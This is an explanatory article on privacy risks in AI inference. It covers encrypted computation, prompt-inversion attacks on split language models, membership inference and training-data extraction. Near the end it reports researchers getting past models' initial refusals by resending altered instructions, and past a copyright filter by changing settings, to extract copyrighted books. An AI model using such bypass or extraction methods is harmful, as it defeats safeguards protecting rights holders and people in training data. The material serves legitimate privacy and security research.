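Apple uses this method to recognise landmarks in photos. The iPhone finds the part of a photo that may show a landmark, converts it into a list of numbers, v, and encrypts the list. For each landmark in its database, the server calculates a similarity score:

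score = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ

The server can read the landmark's numbers, d, but not v. It multiplies encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones and adds the results, which homomorphic encryption can do fairly quickly. The phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match. To save time, the phone tells the server which part of the database to search, and it adds fake queries so that this choice reveals less. Even so, when the developer Jeff Johnson noticed the feature in December 2024, he criticised Apple for turning it on without asking users.

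Secure multiparty computation divides the query among several servers instead. In its simplest form, additive secret sharing, the servers hold random-looking numbers that add up to the real one. Suppose a mole is 6 millimetres wide and a model multiplies the width by 7. The phone works with remainders after division by 100, so it can split 6 into 81 and 25, which add up to 106 and leave 6. One server calculates 7 × 81 = 567 and returns 67. The other calculates 7 × 25 = 175 and returns 75. The phone adds these to get 142, which leaves the correct answer, 42. Neither server learns the width, since any width from 0 to 99 is consistent with the number it received.

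If the weight is also secret, the servers have to communicate for each multiplication. They start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They reveal only the differences between the real numbers and the random ones, p = x − a and q = w − b, and then use:

xw = c + pb + qa + pq

With a = 9 and b = 5, for example, the servers reveal −3 and 2, and the formula gives 45 − 15 + 18 − 6 = 42. The non-linear steps between a model's layers need more rounds of messages. Secrecy is lost if the servers combine their shares, so independent companies have to run the servers.

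Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, measured the cost of both methods on small computers near the user. They then simulated 70 people using a version of AlexNet that classifies heartbeats:

| Method | Response time | Response time without queuing | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server reads the query | 0.185 seconds | 0.045 seconds | 0.0011 watt-hours |
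| Secret sharing among three parties | 76.8 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 0.50 watt-hours |
| Homomorphic encryption | 3,102 seconds | 669 seconds | 20 watt-hours |

The model in the first row was trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the training data but does not hide the query. Homomorphic encryption took almost 17,000 times as long, much more than the roughly thousandfold slowdown given in the paper's abstract. It used 20 watt-hours for one heartbeat, which is more than most phone batteries hold. Neither method stops a customer from using the model's answers to copy it.

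Encrypted inference is much slower for language models, which have far more weights than AlexNet and repeat most of the calculation for every token. Even if each token took only as long as one encrypted AlexNet query in this test, a 200-token answer would take about 37 hours. Faster hardware and newer methods would reduce this, but Anderson and colleagues judged homomorphic encryption to be many orders of magnitude too slow for practical use. They also judged secret sharing impractical, because several independent providers would have to work together on every query.

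## What hybrid inference reveals to the server

Hybrid inference is meant to send the server less of the query, whereas attested servers and encrypted computation take in all of it and try to protect it. The phone does part of the work and uploads intermediate results, next-word predictions, or only the queries that are too hard for it. An honest-but-curious server can often infer much of what the phone doesn't send. The designs also differ in which weights they put on the phone, so they protect the model and the query to different degrees.

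### Cutting one model in two

Suppose the skin company runs its chat feature on its own language model, which is too large for a phone. In split inference, the phone gets the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's first few blocks of layers. To process a prompt x, the phone looks up the row for each token, E(x), and runs its own blocks, F:

h = F(E(x))

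The phone uploads the activations h, which have one row per token. The server runs the remaining blocks and chooses each token of the reply, so it has the whole reply. Any privacy therefore applies only to the prompt, and a reply about preparing for a melanoma operation reveals much of what the prompt asked.

In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the embedding table and the first five blocks come to about 1.6 billion weights, a fifth of the total. The device holder can extract them like any other weights on a phone, but can't use them to answer questions without the rest. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) count it as an advantage of split inference that most of the model stays with its owner (*What Does the Server See?*). Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider proprietary models unsuitable for splitting among several parties, since each party holds some of the weights (*Prompt Inversion Attack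 against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*). A company that starts from a public model could avoid the problem by training only the server's blocks, so that the phone receives only weights that are already public.

### Searching for the prompt that fits

Fan and colleagues' attack, ActInv, works backwards from the activations. The server can't try every possible prompt, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length. It searches over embeddings instead, which it can adjust a little at a time:

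1. It picks a random row of the embedding table for each position in the prompt.
2. It runs these rows through its own copy of the phone's blocks and compares the result with h.
3. It uses gradients to adjust the rows so that the difference shrinks, and repeats this 2,000 times.
4. It replaces each adjusted row with the nearest row in the embedding table, which gives a token.

In a simplified example, each token has only two numbers, (1, 0) for "mole" and (0, 1) for "rash", and the phone's blocks turn (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b). For "mole", the phone uploads (2, 1). The server starts with a guess of (0.5, 0.5), which gives (1.5, 1), and adjusts the guess until the result is close to the upload. It might reach (0.97, 0.05), which gives (1.99, 1.02). The token nearest to that guess is "mole".

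The second step of the attack requires the server to know the phone's blocks and the embedding table. If the skin company runs the server, this is a safe assumption, because it made both halves of the model. A cloud host that runs only the second half wouldn't automatically have the first half, but it could install the app and extract that half from it.

Fan and colleagues tested ActInv on ten models from two families, Qwen3 and Falcon3, with five blocks on the client side. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, a set of conversations between patients and doctors averaging 112. Precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, and recall is the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered:

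| Models | Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 30 billion weights | General questions | 99.8–100% | 98.5–99.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 30 billion weights | Medical conversations | 99.8–100% | 98.5–99.9% |
| Falcon3, 1 to 10 billion weights | General questions | 95.7–99.3% | 92.3–99.1% |
| Falcon3, 1 to 10 billion weights | Medical conversations | 96.8–99.2% | 92.1–99.1% |

With an 8-billion-weight model, the attack took 7.2 minutes per general question on one high-end gaming graphics card. That is fast enough to read a particular patient's prompts, though reading every customer's would be expensive.

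### Why activations identify the prompt

Many researchers had assumed that a language model loses information about its input as it goes along, so that different prompts could lead to the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. If r(s; θ) is the activation at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ, then with probability one:

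s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is very smooth (real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. They construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing on the set where the distance is zero, and they show that ordinary training steps can't push the weights onto it. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activations.

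The proof doesn't hold for tokens with identical embeddings, which are indistinguishable, or when rounding makes slightly different activations equal. Phone models often use heavily rounded weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. It also doesn't establish how far apart the activations are, which matters when the phone adds noise.

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the result into an attack called SipIt. The activation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the attacker can work through the text one token at a time. The attacker tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first activation exactly, keeps it, and does the same for each later token. The attack needs the activations at every position, which are what a phone uploads in split inference.

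Fan and colleagues overstate their case when they write that ActInv inherits SipIt's guarantee of exact recovery. The theorem behind that guarantee compares real prompts, whereas ActInv searches through embeddings that mostly don't correspond to any token, and it could settle on the wrong ones. The evidence for ActInv is its success rate. It matched SipIt's accuracy on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, and took 0.78 minutes per prompt instead of 4.92.

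### Attacks with less knowledge or deeper layers

Researchers first developed inversion attacks for images. Qu and colleagues describe two methods. One adjusts an image until its activations match the observed ones, penalizing unnatural-looking results, and the other searches only among images that a generator network can produce. Pixels vary continuously, so the attacker doesn't have to convert the result into tokens. If the skin company split its image classifier, it would face this older kind of attack, and a slightly blurred reconstruction could still show a patient's mole.

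Text was harder to recover. Qu and colleagues studied systems in which volunteers each run part of a model, with an attacker who receives the activations after three quarters of the layers. When they adapted earlier methods to Llama-65B, a model with 65 billion weights, the best recovered 22.8% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews. Their own attack, PIA, recovered 88.4%. It searches close to real embeddings, checks candidate tokens against the activations and uses a language model to select more readable text.

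An attacker can recover much of a prompt without knowing every weight in the model. When the user had fine-tuned the model and the attacker knew only the public version and the private changes to the layers it ran, PIA still recovered 85.4% of the tokens. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) assumed only that the attacker could send its own prompts through the client's half of the model. They compared the activations for a sentence about a dog and the same sentence about a cat. The activations differed strongly at the changed word and only slightly at the words after it. Each activation therefore mostly reflects its own token, so a classifier can learn to recognise the token without reconstructing the sentence.

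Luo and colleagues trained this classifier on prompts whose text they knew. With unlimited queries, they recovered more than 90% of the tokens, even when the training texts came from a different source than the targets. In one such test, the classifier's accuracy initially fell from 98% to 61% because about a quarter of the tokens in the target texts never occurred in its training data. They fixed this by adding random sequences containing the missing tokens to the training data. With few queries and no training texts, they typically recovered more than half of the tokens.

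Keeping more layers on the phone doesn't stop the server from recovering the query. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from a middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, scoring 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The extra layers also give the phone more work and the device holder more of the company's weights.

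### Noise and missing activations

The phone can alter the activations before uploading them, but the server's half of the model then has to run on the altered values. The simplest methods add random noise or set the smallest activations to zero. Fan and colleagues' own defence, PriPert, chooses which activations to remove by estimating which changes would cause the largest errors when someone tries to reconstruct the prompt.

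They tested all three against ActInv on the medical conversations, using the smallest Qwen3 model. GPT-4o graded the model's answers from 0 to 4:

| Defence | Correct tokens in the reconstruction | Average answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 0.0001 | 99.7% | 2.58 |
| Noise, strength 0.1 | 96.8% | 2.10 |
| Noise, strength 1 | 4.1% | 0.92 |
| Smallest 50% of activations removed | 96.9% | 1.89 |
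| Smallest 90% removed | 40.8% | 0.58 |
| PriPert, 50% removed | 49.4% | 2.17 |
| PriPert, 90% removed | 8.2% | 1.52 |

Compared with the weakest noise setting, which is the closest these results come to an undefended model, PriPert at 50% halves the attacker's precision and lowers average quality from 2.58 to 2.17. But that average includes clarity and style, and the completeness score fell from 1.64 to 0.85. This is a poor result for a medical app, because a fluent answer may still leave out half of what a patient needs to know.

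The right amount of noise also depends on the model. With noise of strength 1, the smallest Falcon3 model's answers scored only 0.97 on average, yet 81% of the tokens in the reconstructed medical prompts were correct. Qu and colleagues recovered 79.5% of tokens despite noise of the same nominal strength. Dong and colleagues tried rounding the activations, randomly dropping some, and adding two kinds of noise, but found no setting that stopped their attack without badly damaging the model's output.

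PriPert's results may be too optimistic, because ActInv wasn't fully adapted to it. ActInv compares activations by the cosine of the angle between them, which only partly ignores the entries the phone has set to zero, although Fan and colleagues argue that it ignores them. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the phone uploads (3, 0). The correct guess, (3, 4), has a cosine of 0.6 with the upload, while the wrong guess, (3, 0), has a cosine of 1, so the attack is drawn towards the wrong answer. An attacker who compared only the entries the phone left in place would avoid this problem and might recover considerably more.

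The defence also takes 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on the desktop graphics card used in the tests. A phone would probably take much longer. Fan and colleagues suggest protecting only names and rare terms, which reduces the time to about 1.2 seconds, though the software would then have to identify which words to protect.

### Limiting the information that leaves the phone

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) aims to reduce the mutual information between the prompt x and the uploaded activations A. Mutual information, written I(x; A), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about x. It is zero if the activations reveal nothing about the prompt.

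A small trainable module, called a privacy adapter, follows each of the phone's four blocks. It compresses every row of activations to a few hundred numbers and expands it again. During training, a second network tries to recover the tokens, and the adapters learn to prevent this while keeping the model good at predicting the next word. The original model stays unchanged. For a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the adapters add about 17 million weights to the phone.

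The adapter's output has to replace the original activations. If the adapter only added a small correction, each result would still correspond to exactly one original, and an attacker could undo the change. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that adapters that added corrections reduced the accuracy of the attacker network they were trained against to about 50%, but a new attacker trained on the finished system recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

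They also give an upper limit on any attacker's chance of recovering the exact prompt:

P(exact recovery) ≤ (I(x; A) + 1) / log N

N is the number of possible prompts, and the formula holds only if they are all equally likely. If every patient asked the same question, the server could guess it without any activations. Compression alone doesn't guarantee much protection. Even at 8 bits per number, 256 numbers can carry 2,048 bits, and identifying one of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens takes only 15 bits. Any protection comes from what the adapters learn, so only testing can show how strong it is.

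Noorbakhsh and colleagues compare their method with others using attack rates of about 51% on all three of their datasets. These figures match the results for the network that the adapters had trained against. A new attacker did better, especially on the airline reviews:

| Dataset | Tokens recovered, no defence | Tokens recovered, with adapters | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, with adapters |
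|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 63.4% | 33.7 | 90.1 |
| Medical notes | 88.7% | 53.7% | 25.9 | 60.1 |
| Legal cases | 96.7% | 53.8% | 7.8 | 11.9 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The adapters more than doubled it on two of the three datasets. Strong random noise was far worse, raising perplexity on the medical notes to more than 4,000 in a separate comparison. The adapters slowed the whole process by only 5.6 to 8.4% when a small computer stood in for the phone.

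The tokens that the adapters hide tend to be more revealing. At the strongest setting, the attacker recovered 88 to 99% of common words and punctuation, but only 54 to 58% of everything else. In one airline review, the attacker got a route code wrong but recovered the airline's name. Even one recovered word, such as the name of a drug, can reveal a patient's diagnosis.

### Pairing models that read different texts

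Another design keeps the private text away from the large model altogether. The phone has a complete small language model, which reads both the user's question and a private text, such as the patient's medical notes. A large model on the server reads only the question. (In speculative decoding, by contrast, both models read the whole prompt.) At each step, both models give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the system mixes the two:

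p = α · p_cloud + (1 − α) · p_phone

Suppose a patient asks which cream to use, and the notes on the phone describe a fungal infection. The server's model gives "steroid" a probability of 0.7 and "antifungal" 0.2. The phone's model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With α = 0.3, "steroid" gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, while "antifungal" gets 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 and goes into the answer.

If the server does the mixing, the phone has to upload its probabilities, from which the server's operator learns directly that the notes point to a fungal infection. If the phone does the mixing, it sends only the chosen token, which the server needs to predict the next one. But the operator can still see that the server's own top prediction was "steroid" and can guess why the phone chose a different token.

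Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, measured both kinds of leak. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who attacked partly shielded models.) They built two sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one medical and one about everyday situations. Each question has a private passage that helps to answer it. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to suggest which phrases in each passage gave away the answer, then checked them by hand. In one example, the public question asks which drug would improve a man's survival, and the private passage gives his age and describes severe heart failure.

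Pairing a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on the server with a 1.5-billion-weight one on the phone raised accuracy on the everyday questions to 70.8%. The small model alone, with the private text, scored 55.9%, and the large model alone, without that text, scored 35.6%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the leak by listing the 100 most likely tokens at every step and counting how many tokens from the private phrases appeared in at least one list. The lists came from the phone's probabilities if it uploaded them, and otherwise from the server's own predictions, which depend on the tokens chosen so far. In an initial test with 200 examples, the lists contained about 60% of the private tokens with uploaded probabilities and 50% when the phone sent only the chosen tokens. On the full medical set, the figures were 56.6% and 43.0%. A pair of Llama models leaked more, at 68.5% and 58.8%.

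### What the server could have guessed anyway

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the same tokens the server would have listed without the private text, so these percentages are hard to interpret. Any medical model answering a question about heart drugs will list words such as "heart" and "failure". The 100 tokens listed at each step are less than 0.1% of Qwen's vocabulary, but an answer can have up to 256 steps, so the combined list could contain as many as 25,600 different tokens, or 17% of the vocabulary.

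Another of their experiments suggests that a substantial part of the 43.0% would have appeared anyway. They made the phone increasingly reluctant to choose tokens that its own model preferred more strongly than the server's did. At the most extreme setting, accuracy on the medical questions fell to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options, yet the lists still contained 25.6% of the private tokens. This isn't a true baseline, because the answers still depended on the private text and were probably much less coherent than normal ones.

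The researchers also asked the server's model to reconstruct the private passages from the lists. Its attempts contained 41.1% of the words in the originals with uploaded probabilities and 39.2% with chosen tokens. As before, a model that received only the question would also get some words right, including very common ones. A better test would repeat the reconstruction with the question alone, or with answers written with another patient's notes, and count only the improvement over that baseline.

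### Hiding the phone's predictions

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called CoVeil. When the server does the mixing, CoVeil uploads a token's probability only if its estimated benefit to the answer outweighs a privacy penalty. The penalty is the difference between the two models' probabilities for that token, multiplied by an adjustable weight. CoVeil cut the measured leak by 75.7% on the medical questions and 87.2% on the everyday ones, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

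Little of this reduction comes from the privacy-cost term. Setting its weight to zero gives almost the same results, because the formula then uploads only the probability of the token chosen from the mixture, and the server would learn that token anyway. The original design unnecessarily uploaded probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

The reduction also covers only the uploaded probabilities. The server still has every token in the answer, because it selects them. It can use its own predictions to make the same lists as when the phone does the mixing. Without a defence, those lists contained 43.0% of the private tokens on the medical set. CoVeil is designed to leave the selected tokens almost unchanged, so this leak probably stays about the same size.

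When the phone does the mixing, CoVeil can only choose a different token, which may make the answer worse:

| Weight of the privacy cost | Accuracy on medical questions | Private tokens in the server's lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 43.0% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 20.2% | 25.6% |

An answer that makes good use of private notes will usually reveal something about them. If the patient's notes are the reason for recommending an antifungal cream, a server that reads the answer will see that recommendation however it is worded.

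Paired decoding puts a complete model on the phone, but it can be a small public one, and the large model's weights stay on the server. However, the phone needs the large model's probabilities to do the mixing, and CoVeil needs them in both arrangements. A modified app could record the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step. Carlini and colleagues needed many restricted queries to reconstruct such lists, and OpenAI and Google have since made this harder. A company that adopted paired decoding would send the lists to every customer. The lists would also make distillation easier, because they contain much more information than the text of an answer.

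### Sending only the hard queries

A simpler hybrid app answers easy queries on the phone and forwards the rest. Some apps use a separate small model, called a router, to decide which queries to forward, and others forward a query when the local model's confidence is low.

Forwarding a query exposes its contents, and the decision to forward it can also reveal something about the user. Suppose 1,000 patients use the skin app and 20 of them have melanoma. The local model is unsure about 12 of the 20 melanomas and 98 of the 980 harmless moles, and forwards those 110 photos. Melanoma affects 2% of all the patients, but about 11% (12 of 110) of those whose photos are forwarded. The server's operator could infer this higher risk without opening the photo, and so could a network observer who knows how the app works and notices the upload.

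An attested server protects the photo, but anyone watching the network can still see that the phone sent one. Uploading some easy photos at random would weaken this signal. If the app also forwarded a tenth of the photos it was sure about, the server would receive about 199 photos, of which about 13 would show melanoma, so the chance that an uploaded photo shows melanoma would fall to 6 or 7%. But photos from about 89 more patients would leave their phones. Waiting a random time before each upload would make it harder to tell when a patient took the photo, but would also delay the answer.

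An app can also route by sensitivity and keep private questions on the phone, even if the local model answers them poorly. The resulting gaps can reveal information to the server. If a patient's questions about sunscreen suddenly stop arriving while the app is still in use, the patient may have moved to a more private topic. Routing mistakes matter more here, because a router that fails to recognise a sensitive question sends it to the server in full. Detecting the word "biopsy" is easy, but it is harder to recognise that a question about how to explain needing Tuesdays off to an employer is sensitive.

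The phone receives the whole local model and the router, while the remote model's weights stay on the server. With a better local model, the router forwards fewer queries, which protects patients better but also gives every device holder a more valuable model to copy. This conflict disappears if the local model is public, but if its accuracy comes from the company's own fine-tuning, the company has to choose between keeping that work secret and keeping more photos on the phone.

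### Removing names before sending

The phone can also remove identifying details from a query before forwarding it. It might replace "Anna Berg from Tromsø" with "[PERSON] from [PLACE]", keep a list of the replacements, and put the real names back into the answer. The list never leaves the phone. A small public model can find the names, so this step doesn't expose any of the company's weights.

Replacing names with placeholders works well when only the name is sensitive, but in medical questions the sensitive part is often the rest of the text. The heart patient's passage in Zhang and colleagues' dataset contains no name, but it gives his age, ethnicity and the severity of his illness. If the server's operator also knows which account sent the query, it doesn't need the name to identify the patient. Even without an account, a combination of age, town and a rare disease may fit only one person.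 Using the same placeholder for a person in every query helps the model follow a conversation, but it also lets the operator connect the queries and collect more details about that person.

Removing the medical details too would leave the server with little useful information. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Llama models, the large model answered 38.7% of the medical questions correctly when it had only the public part, and 66.4% when it worked with a small model that could read the private passage. These questions were selected because the private passage was decisive, so the loss would be smaller for many everyday queries. But when patients ask about their own symptoms, the model usually needs the details that identify the illness.

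## What a finished model reveals about its training data

Keeping queries on the phone does not protect the patients whose photos trained the skin company's model, because the risk to them comes from the weights. Training can fit the weights so closely to those photos that someone can later recover information about an individual photo from the model, which researchers call memorisation.

Researchers measure what a model reveals about its training data with two kinds of attack. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce a record that they may never have seen. Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a model were trained only on photos of cancer patients, confirming that someone's photo was in the training data would confirm their diagnosis. Suri, Zhang and Evans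 (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, note that membership alone does little harm in most situations, and that researchers mainly use it as a sign of what else a model might leak.

### Testing whether a photo was in the training data

A classifier's loss on a photo measures how far its answer is from the correct one. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is −ln p. Training lowers the loss on the training photos, so in the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a photo was in the training set if its loss is below some threshold.

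In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that treats low loss on a photo as a sign that the photo was in the training data. The model they attacked sorts small photos into ten categories. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training data. Some photos are so easy that a model classifies them confidently whether or not it was trained on them.

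The researchers' own attack, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each photo:

1. The attacker trains many imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. Half of them have the photo in their training data and half don't.
2. The attacker records each shadow model's confidence in the correct label and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve.
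3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the photo and another to those trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model and divides the height of the first curve at the observed φ by the height of the second. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the photo was a member.

Suppose an attacker has photos of two moles, one unusual and one ordinary, and all the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1:

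| | Unusual mole | Ordinary mole |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ, trained with the photo | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Average φ, trained without it | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Target model's φ | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Target model's loss | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.4 | 1.0 |

The simple attack would pick the ordinary mole because its loss is lower. LiRA gives no evidence either way for that photo, since every model does well on it. For the unusual mole, the target's result is 7.4 times as likely if the photo was in the training data as if it was not. Patients with unusual conditions are therefore often the easiest to identify.

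### Why the false-positive rate matters

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members (people whose data was used in training) that it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are members. An attack that finds half of the members with a false-positive rate of 10% flags 500 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly. An attack that finds only 8.4% of the members, but with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, flags 84 people correctly and 99 wrongly. The second attack is much more dangerous to the people it flags, because about 46% of them are members, compared with about 5% for the first.

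Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Average accuracy can hide the difference between a useless attack and a serious one:

| Training data | Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, 10 categories | Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Photos, 10 categories | LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |
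| Photos, 100 categories | Loss threshold | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Photos, 100 categories | LiRA | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| Wikipedia text | Loss threshold | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia text | LiRA | 65.6% | 1.4% |

The model with 100 categories classified all its training photos correctly but only 60% of new ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. The skin company could calculate this ratio before releasing its app, without running an attack.

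### Membership inference on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models because the attacker has to train many shadow models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

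Models trained on their data only once, as is common for large models, had AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699. The largest model had an AUC of only 0.553 because its training set was also larger. When the training set stayed the same size, larger models leaked more. Repeating the data also increased the risk. A 44-million-weight model trained once on all its data had an AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.744 for one trained twice on half of it.

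Weaker attacks had appeared to do better, with AUCs of about 0.8. Many studies of these attacks used older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attack can tell these groups apart by subject and style, without detecting membership.

### What access to the weights adds

In the cloud, the skin company could return only a label, limit the number of queries and replace the model if someone finds a leak. It loses this control once someone extracts the weights, because that person can compute exact probabilities and run unlimited queries that the company can't see. In paired decoding, if the server sends its probabilities to the phone, the device holder can use them to test the large model for leaks too.

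Anyone who has the weights can also compute gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to fit a record better. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) proposed using gradients for membership inference, because a model's gradients on training records probably differ from those on new ones. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) argued mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the loss contains all the information useful for this inference. Suri and colleagues showed that these assumptions don't hold for the usual training method, and built an attack that uses the weights directly.

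On a dataset of shopping records, the attack on the weights found 7.52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.98% for LiRA, a black-box attack. The results were much closer on two image datasets, where it found 0.51% and 0.89% of members and LiRA found 0.63% on both. The models were tiny, and the attacker had to know every other record in the training set, which few real attackers would. Without that knowledge, the attack became far weaker. Access to the weights did add something, because another black-box attack with the same knowledge had an AUC of 0.737 on a smaller version of the shopping data, compared with 0.791 for the attack on the weights.

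In practice, people who hold the device benefit mostly from seeing exact probabilities and having unlimited attempts. The attacks on partly shielded phone models described earlier also relied on a copied model's confidence, not on gradients.

Hiding a language model's probabilities may protect its training data less than it seems. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) compares the model's continuations with the suspected text, and does as well as or better than methods that need the loss. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) uses the continuations to estimate the hidden probabilities. On commercial models, it identified an average of 42.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. This false-positive rate is 50 times the one in Carlini and colleagues' comparison, and most accusations would be false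 if few of the candidates were members.

### Getting a model to repeat its training text

In 2021, another team led by Carlini generated 600,000 passages with the language model GPT-2. They checked 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The longest passage they recovered was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

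The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Models choose tokens partly at random, so a more informative measure is the probability of producing the exact continuation:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability of the next correct token, given all the text before it. Even if every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, P is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and an attacker would need around 194 attempts on average. A high P for a long passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation. Anyone with the weights can calculate P in a single pass, without generating any text.

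*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. The researchers moved through each book 10 characters at a time and counted a passage as memorised if P was at least 0.1%. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers extracted a nearly perfect copy of that book by giving the model only its first few words and using beam search, which compares several possible continuations at once. The commercial interfaces in the later study didn't offer beam search.

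Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent altered versions of the instruction until one got through. Their results for the same *Harry Potter* book were:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests | Initial refusal |
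|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk. The percentages count only passages of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly. As a check, the researchers ran the attack on a novel published after the models were trained, and it failed on all four models. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

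GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. It may have memorised more, so the researchers tried again from the start of each later chapter. Google's service cut off some answers with a notice about copyrighted text until the researchers changed their settings. They told the companies about their results in September 2025. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December. A provider can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't remove the copies of Llama 3.1 70B that people have already downloaded.

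Famous books are an extreme case because many copies of them circulate online. An attacker can also detect that a text was in the training set without being able to extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it. An attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them.

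### Small models and private data

A fine-tuned model in an app can reveal more about the records used for fine-tuning than about those used in the original training. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets and often goes through them several times, which leaves stronger traces of each record.

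Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied image classifiers made in much the same way as the skin company's. They give a formula for how often LiRA would identify a particular photo:

TPR = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − g)

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and g is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unusual mole (g = 2) has a 14% chance of being detected if it was in the training data, while the ordinary mole (g = 0.1) has a 0.14% chance.

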